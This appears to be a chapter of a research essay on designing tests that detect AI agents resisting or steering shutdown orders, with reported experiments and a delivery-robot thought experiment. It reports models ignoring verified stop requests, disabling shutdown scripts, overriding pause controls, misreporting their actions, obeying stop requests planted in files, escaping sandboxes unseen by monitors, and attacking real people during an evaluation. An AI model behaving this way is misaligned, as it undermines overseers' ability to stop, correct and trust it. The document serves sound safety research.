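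The recordings covered 50 tasks from each of two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. The six kinds of request were a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a failure elsewhere that needed the computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a nearly exhausted budget. With ten insertion points for each, this made 63,000 tests.

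The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller experiments without the signature check. In some of these, they hid stop requests in files and database results that the model read during its task. A model should ignore such a request, because anyone who can edit a file could plant one. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

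| Model | Did not comply, request verifiable | Did not comply, request not verifiable | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

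When stop requests carried no signature to check, Fable 5 often carried on working after a genuine request but almost never obeyed a planted one. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all requests of both kinds. A designer who measured only non-compliance would prefer Gemini, even though a stranger could stop it by editing a spreadsheet. Tests therefore need to count both failures to obey genuine requests and obedience to planted ones, and the agent needs some way to recognise its supervisor.

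Verification did not remove all resistance. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the software had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these may be slips, since in 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses there, the model agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone. In others, the model put the task first or said it was nearly finished. When a budget warning ordered Kimi K3 to stop, it took the warning as a reason to hurry up and apply its fix. Without the signature check, 77 per cent of non-compliant responses neither refused nor postponed, and in most cases the model just kept working. A test that looks only for refusals would miss these responses.

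These figures are already becoming outdated, because Fable 5 has a successor, Fable 5.2, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The models in the table differ enough that a designer should test the model in use.

### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. The models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. A trial counted as resistance if the model answered further problems anyway, for example by disabling the script.

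An instruction to allow the shutdown nearly eliminated resistance in two of the three most capable models, but the third, Grok 4, still resisted in 72 per cent of runs. According to Thorstad, adding that the instruction applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67 per cent. Telling it that the instruction took priority over all others reduced the rate to 2 per cent. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

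In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue that unclear instructions explain much of this behaviour. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. With no warning of a shutdown, the model complied immediately in 7 per cent of runs. When the instructions said that a shutdown message might come and that the model must comply, this rose to 84 per cent. When they also said that shutdown took priority over the maths problems, and explained how to carry it out, it rose to 100 per cent.

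The first figure makes the model look worse than it was, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including saving results or looking at a file first. They also ran a version in which the shutdown request came after the model had submitted its answers. In that version the model complied every time, even with the original instructions.

The researchers added news of a replacement to the clear instructions to provoke any drive to survive, but the model complied every time with or without it. This counts against Thorstad's reading that the news helped persuade the models to stop.

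The dispute is over what clear instructions change. A commenter on the post argued that a model may correctly predict that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but give more weight to an explicit order. Developers cannot write such an order for every situation. One of the researchers replied that the goal of finishing the current task was enough to explain the results, so the results were not evidence of a general drive to keep running, though they did not rule one out.

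Both sides therefore accept that the unfinished task gives the model an incentive to resist. This matters for reward design because, if training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, an order to stop halfway produces a negative value gap whether or not the agent has a survival drive.

### What an obedience score leaves open

None of these experiments varied the reward used in training, so they cannot show which reward led to the behaviour. A model might resist a shutdown because it had learned to value finished work, or because it had learned to follow instructions and received two that conflicted. Biyani and colleagues add that they tested only goals stated in the prompt, and that a model with harmful goals from training might resist more.

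An agent with a perfect obedience score may still be avoiding instructions, even when the designer knows the reward. The delivery robot with a penalty of 50 is an example.

Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant under their method. Their models could not do this, because each one was shown a recorded history that already ended in a request. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task, where the agent can tamper with it, as Schlatter and colleagues did. That would reveal an agent that disables the mechanism, but not one that stays out of its supervisor's sight.

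Some other experiments from 2026 come closer. Cullen and colleagues' test questions, described in the previous section, let a model choose whether to change the probability of a shutdown, but only by answering a written question. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office tasks on a computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. In three tasks, the shortcut was to override controls that were about to pause or shut something down.

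The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs. Each task came in eight versions so that the researchers could change one factor at a time. Blocking the official procedure increased the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 out of 210 runs. Saying that success was critical made no difference. Two versions allowed the shortcut, but in one of them it no longer helped with the task. Models took it 7.6 percentage points less often in that version than in the other, which suggests that they took it partly because of what it achieved. A designer can use the same comparison to test for steering.

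### Two buildings that differ in one respect

A test of how the agent responds to commands should vary whether its behaviour affects when they arrive. Suppose the delivery robot works in two identical buildings, with the same parcels and rewards. In the first, the supervisor stops half of the trips through the lobby and none on the back route. In the second, an order to stop comes by radio on half of all trips, whichever route the robot takes. If the robot obeys every order and receives no reward for stopping, its average returns are as follows.

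| | Lobby | Back route |
|---|---|---|
| Orders depend on the route | 5 | 9 |
| Orders come by radio | 5 | 4 |

A robot that is avoiding orders should take the back route only in the first building. If it takes the back route in both buildings, it probably has some other reason, such as a smoother floor.

The two buildings must also be equally easy to work in. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, so an honest route that worked in only one building could produce a difference unrelated to orders.

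The robot must also be able to learn which building it is in. The simplest method is to train separate copies of the agent, several in each building because training runs vary. This shows what the reward and the learning algorithm produce together. To test a single agent, the designer could train it in both buildings with a sign at each entrance. Otherwise, a robot that learned to use the back route in the first building might keep using it in the second only because of its earlier training.

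If the agent is a language model, the designer can tell it in the instructions how stops will be decided. In one version of a programming task, an overseer reads the agent's progress notes and stops the work if something looks wrong. In the other, software stops the work at times chosen randomly in advance, at the same overall rate. If the agent leaves problems out of its notes only in the first version, it may be trying to keep the overseer from stopping the work.

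In each run, the designer should record how many commands the agent received, how hard they were, and how much reward it gave up to change either. Distance on the building plan can again measure difficulty. To find how much reward the robot will give up, the designer can gradually lengthen the back route until the robot returns to the lobby. By the steering rule, the size of the value gap is the loss from the detour at that point divided by the change in the probability of a command.

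The back route lowers the probability of an order by 0.5, so a robot with a value gap of −10 should keep taking it until the detour loses 5 units of reward. If the robot stops at a loss of 2, it is acting as if the gap were −4. It may have learned to expect less reward from a delivery, or to expect orders on only a fifth of its trips. The designer can compare this implied gap with the one calculated from the reward.

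Small effects take many runs to detect. If steering reduces the share of runs in which an order is given from 50 to 45 per cent, the designer needs about 1,600 runs in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a drop from 1 to 0.5 per cent takes about 4,700 runs in each condition. Counting detours is usually quicker than counting orders, because the robot has no reason to make detours in the building with the radio.

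### Changing the compliance term

The designer can then retrain the agent with different compliance terms and check whether its behaviour changes as the value gap predicts. The table gives predictions for the original example, in which a delivery is worth 10, each detour loses 1, and the supervisor stops half the trips through the lobby.

| Bonus for obeying | Penalty for disobeying | Response to an order | Value gap | Prediction where orders depend on the route |
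|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Disobey | 0 | Goes through the lobby |
| 0 | 5 | Disobey | −5 | Takes the back route |
| 0 | 50 | Obey | −10 | Takes the back route |
| 10 | 5 | Obey | 0 | Goes through the lobby |
| 15 | 0 | Obey | 5 | Blocks the lobby |

When orders come by radio, the robot should go through the lobby in every row, because neither detour changes the odds. It is best to write down the predictions before the tests, because comparing several routes, orders and parcels will probably turn up some difference by chance.

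If the robot's behavior matches the table, the compliance term is very likely responsible. If it takes the back route even when the gap is zero, the designer has either miscalculated the gap or missed another advantage of that route. A robot that never steers is the hardest result to interpret, because too little training or a hidden incentive could also explain it. The designer should include a version with a large gap and a detour that is very easy to find. If even that robot never steers, the designer can't be sure the test detects steering and should give its other negative results little weight.

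Someone who buys a finished model cannot retrain it, but can change how much an order disrupts the task. For example, one version of the instructions could say that partial work counts and another that it doesn't. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did something similar in their version with the shutdown after the task. Such a test shows how the model responds to a value gap in that task, but it doesn't reveal the reward used to train the model.

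### Telling steering from innocent behaviour

A change in the number of orders can have harmless causes, and each of them needs its own check.

| Reading | What the tests would show | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The agent gives up reward to get fewer orders | It makes fewer mistakes | Have an independent reviewer count the trips that needed an order |
| Provocation | Orders become more frequent or easier as the bonus rises | It asks for help when it is unsure | See whether the extra orders come where something is unclear |
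| Influence | Orders change after the agent speaks | It passed on useful facts | Compare the orders with those of a reviewer who knows the facts |

A careful agent is the easiest to misjudge, because an agent that hides its mistakes also receives fewer orders. Suppose a supervisor gives a delivery robot 50 orders in its first 100 trips and 10 in a later 100. A reviewer whom the robot cannot influence then checks the labels from the later trips. If 10 parcels had wrong addresses, the robot has probably learned to check labels before it sets off. If 50 did, it is getting wrong parcels past the supervisor.

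A robot that checks labels only to prevent orders will stop checking them where orders come by radio, so the paired buildings will make it look as if it is steering. In a sense it is, but it prevents orders by making them unnecessary, which is what the designer wants. The paired buildings alone may not distinguish it from a robot that hides its mistakes, but the reviewer's count does.

Task-completion scores do little to show whether an agent is careful. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note that many benchmarks give an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly the same score as one that checked it, and may penalise an agent for pausing to ask. They say a pause is justified when information is missing, when the agent cannot confirm the current state, or when nobody has authorised a step with serious consequences. A designer can mark these points in the test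 tasks beforehand. An agent that asks for instructions mainly at these points is careful. If a larger bonus makes it ask more often where nothing is unclear, it is provoking orders.

Influence is hard to find in averages, as the experiments on user feedback and the example of parcels worth 2 and 18 showed. The designer should therefore look at the results for each supervisor and each kind of parcel separately.

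Testing should include checking the agent's reports against the system's records. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that a Gemini model described a transfer of funds as approved by the finance department when it was not. Another said that it had avoided bypassing the shutdown controls, although it had modified them. The researchers caution that such mismatches do not prove deliberate deception. A designer testing for an incentive can check whether false reports become more common when an order would reduce the agent's reward more, without settling whether they are deliberate. The accuracy of the agent's reports also bears on whether the supervisor can remain vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, which no test of obedience can establish.

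### Models that suspect a test

All these comparisons assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in deployment. A small robot controller may not notice any difference, but many language models do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes tests of new models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

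An agent may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness inside the model. The audit linked such signs to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

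A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse as a result. Some runs in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment suggest that it can behave worse. After the shutdown warning, the model failed to comply immediately in 16 per cent of runs, and in 89 per cent of those it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. It may have resisted because it treated getting around the shutdown as the puzzle.

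A paired test offers some protection, because if the model is equally suspicious in both environments, suspicion alone should not produce a difference between them. Suspicion could still hide a difference, since a model that behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test will not steer in either environment. The evolution strategy that passed its supervisor's simulation did something similar.

Using real work makes a test harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues had two language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the stop request included, the estimates averaged 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.95 for SWE-bench, but 0.79 for the conversations in SWE-chat. Genuine transcripts from a separate collection averaged 0.81, so the judges rated the SWE-chat tests about as likely to be evaluations as real use. However, these judges were not the models under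 test, and a newer model may notice clues they missed. A designer could use such judges to check that both environments in a pair look equally realistic.

If an agent suspects that it is being tested, the absence of steering is weak evidence about what it would do at work, but the designer should take any steering seriously. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which a model attempted a cyberattack on real people during an AISI evaluation. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were not real, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

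A designer who watches for steering should measure it directly instead of relying on a monitor's alerts. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions. For earlier models, the figure was below 15 per cent. For the delivery robot, a position log that it cannot edit would be a better record of its detours than a monitor's assessment.

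The comparison can also run during ordinary work. On randomly chosen days, the robot's orders could come by radio regardless of its route, with a sign at the entrance marking those days. The robot would carry real parcels on every day of the comparison, so it would have no separate test to recognise. Some good deliveries would be lost to random orders, and the supervisor would still need a way to stop a dangerous trip herself.
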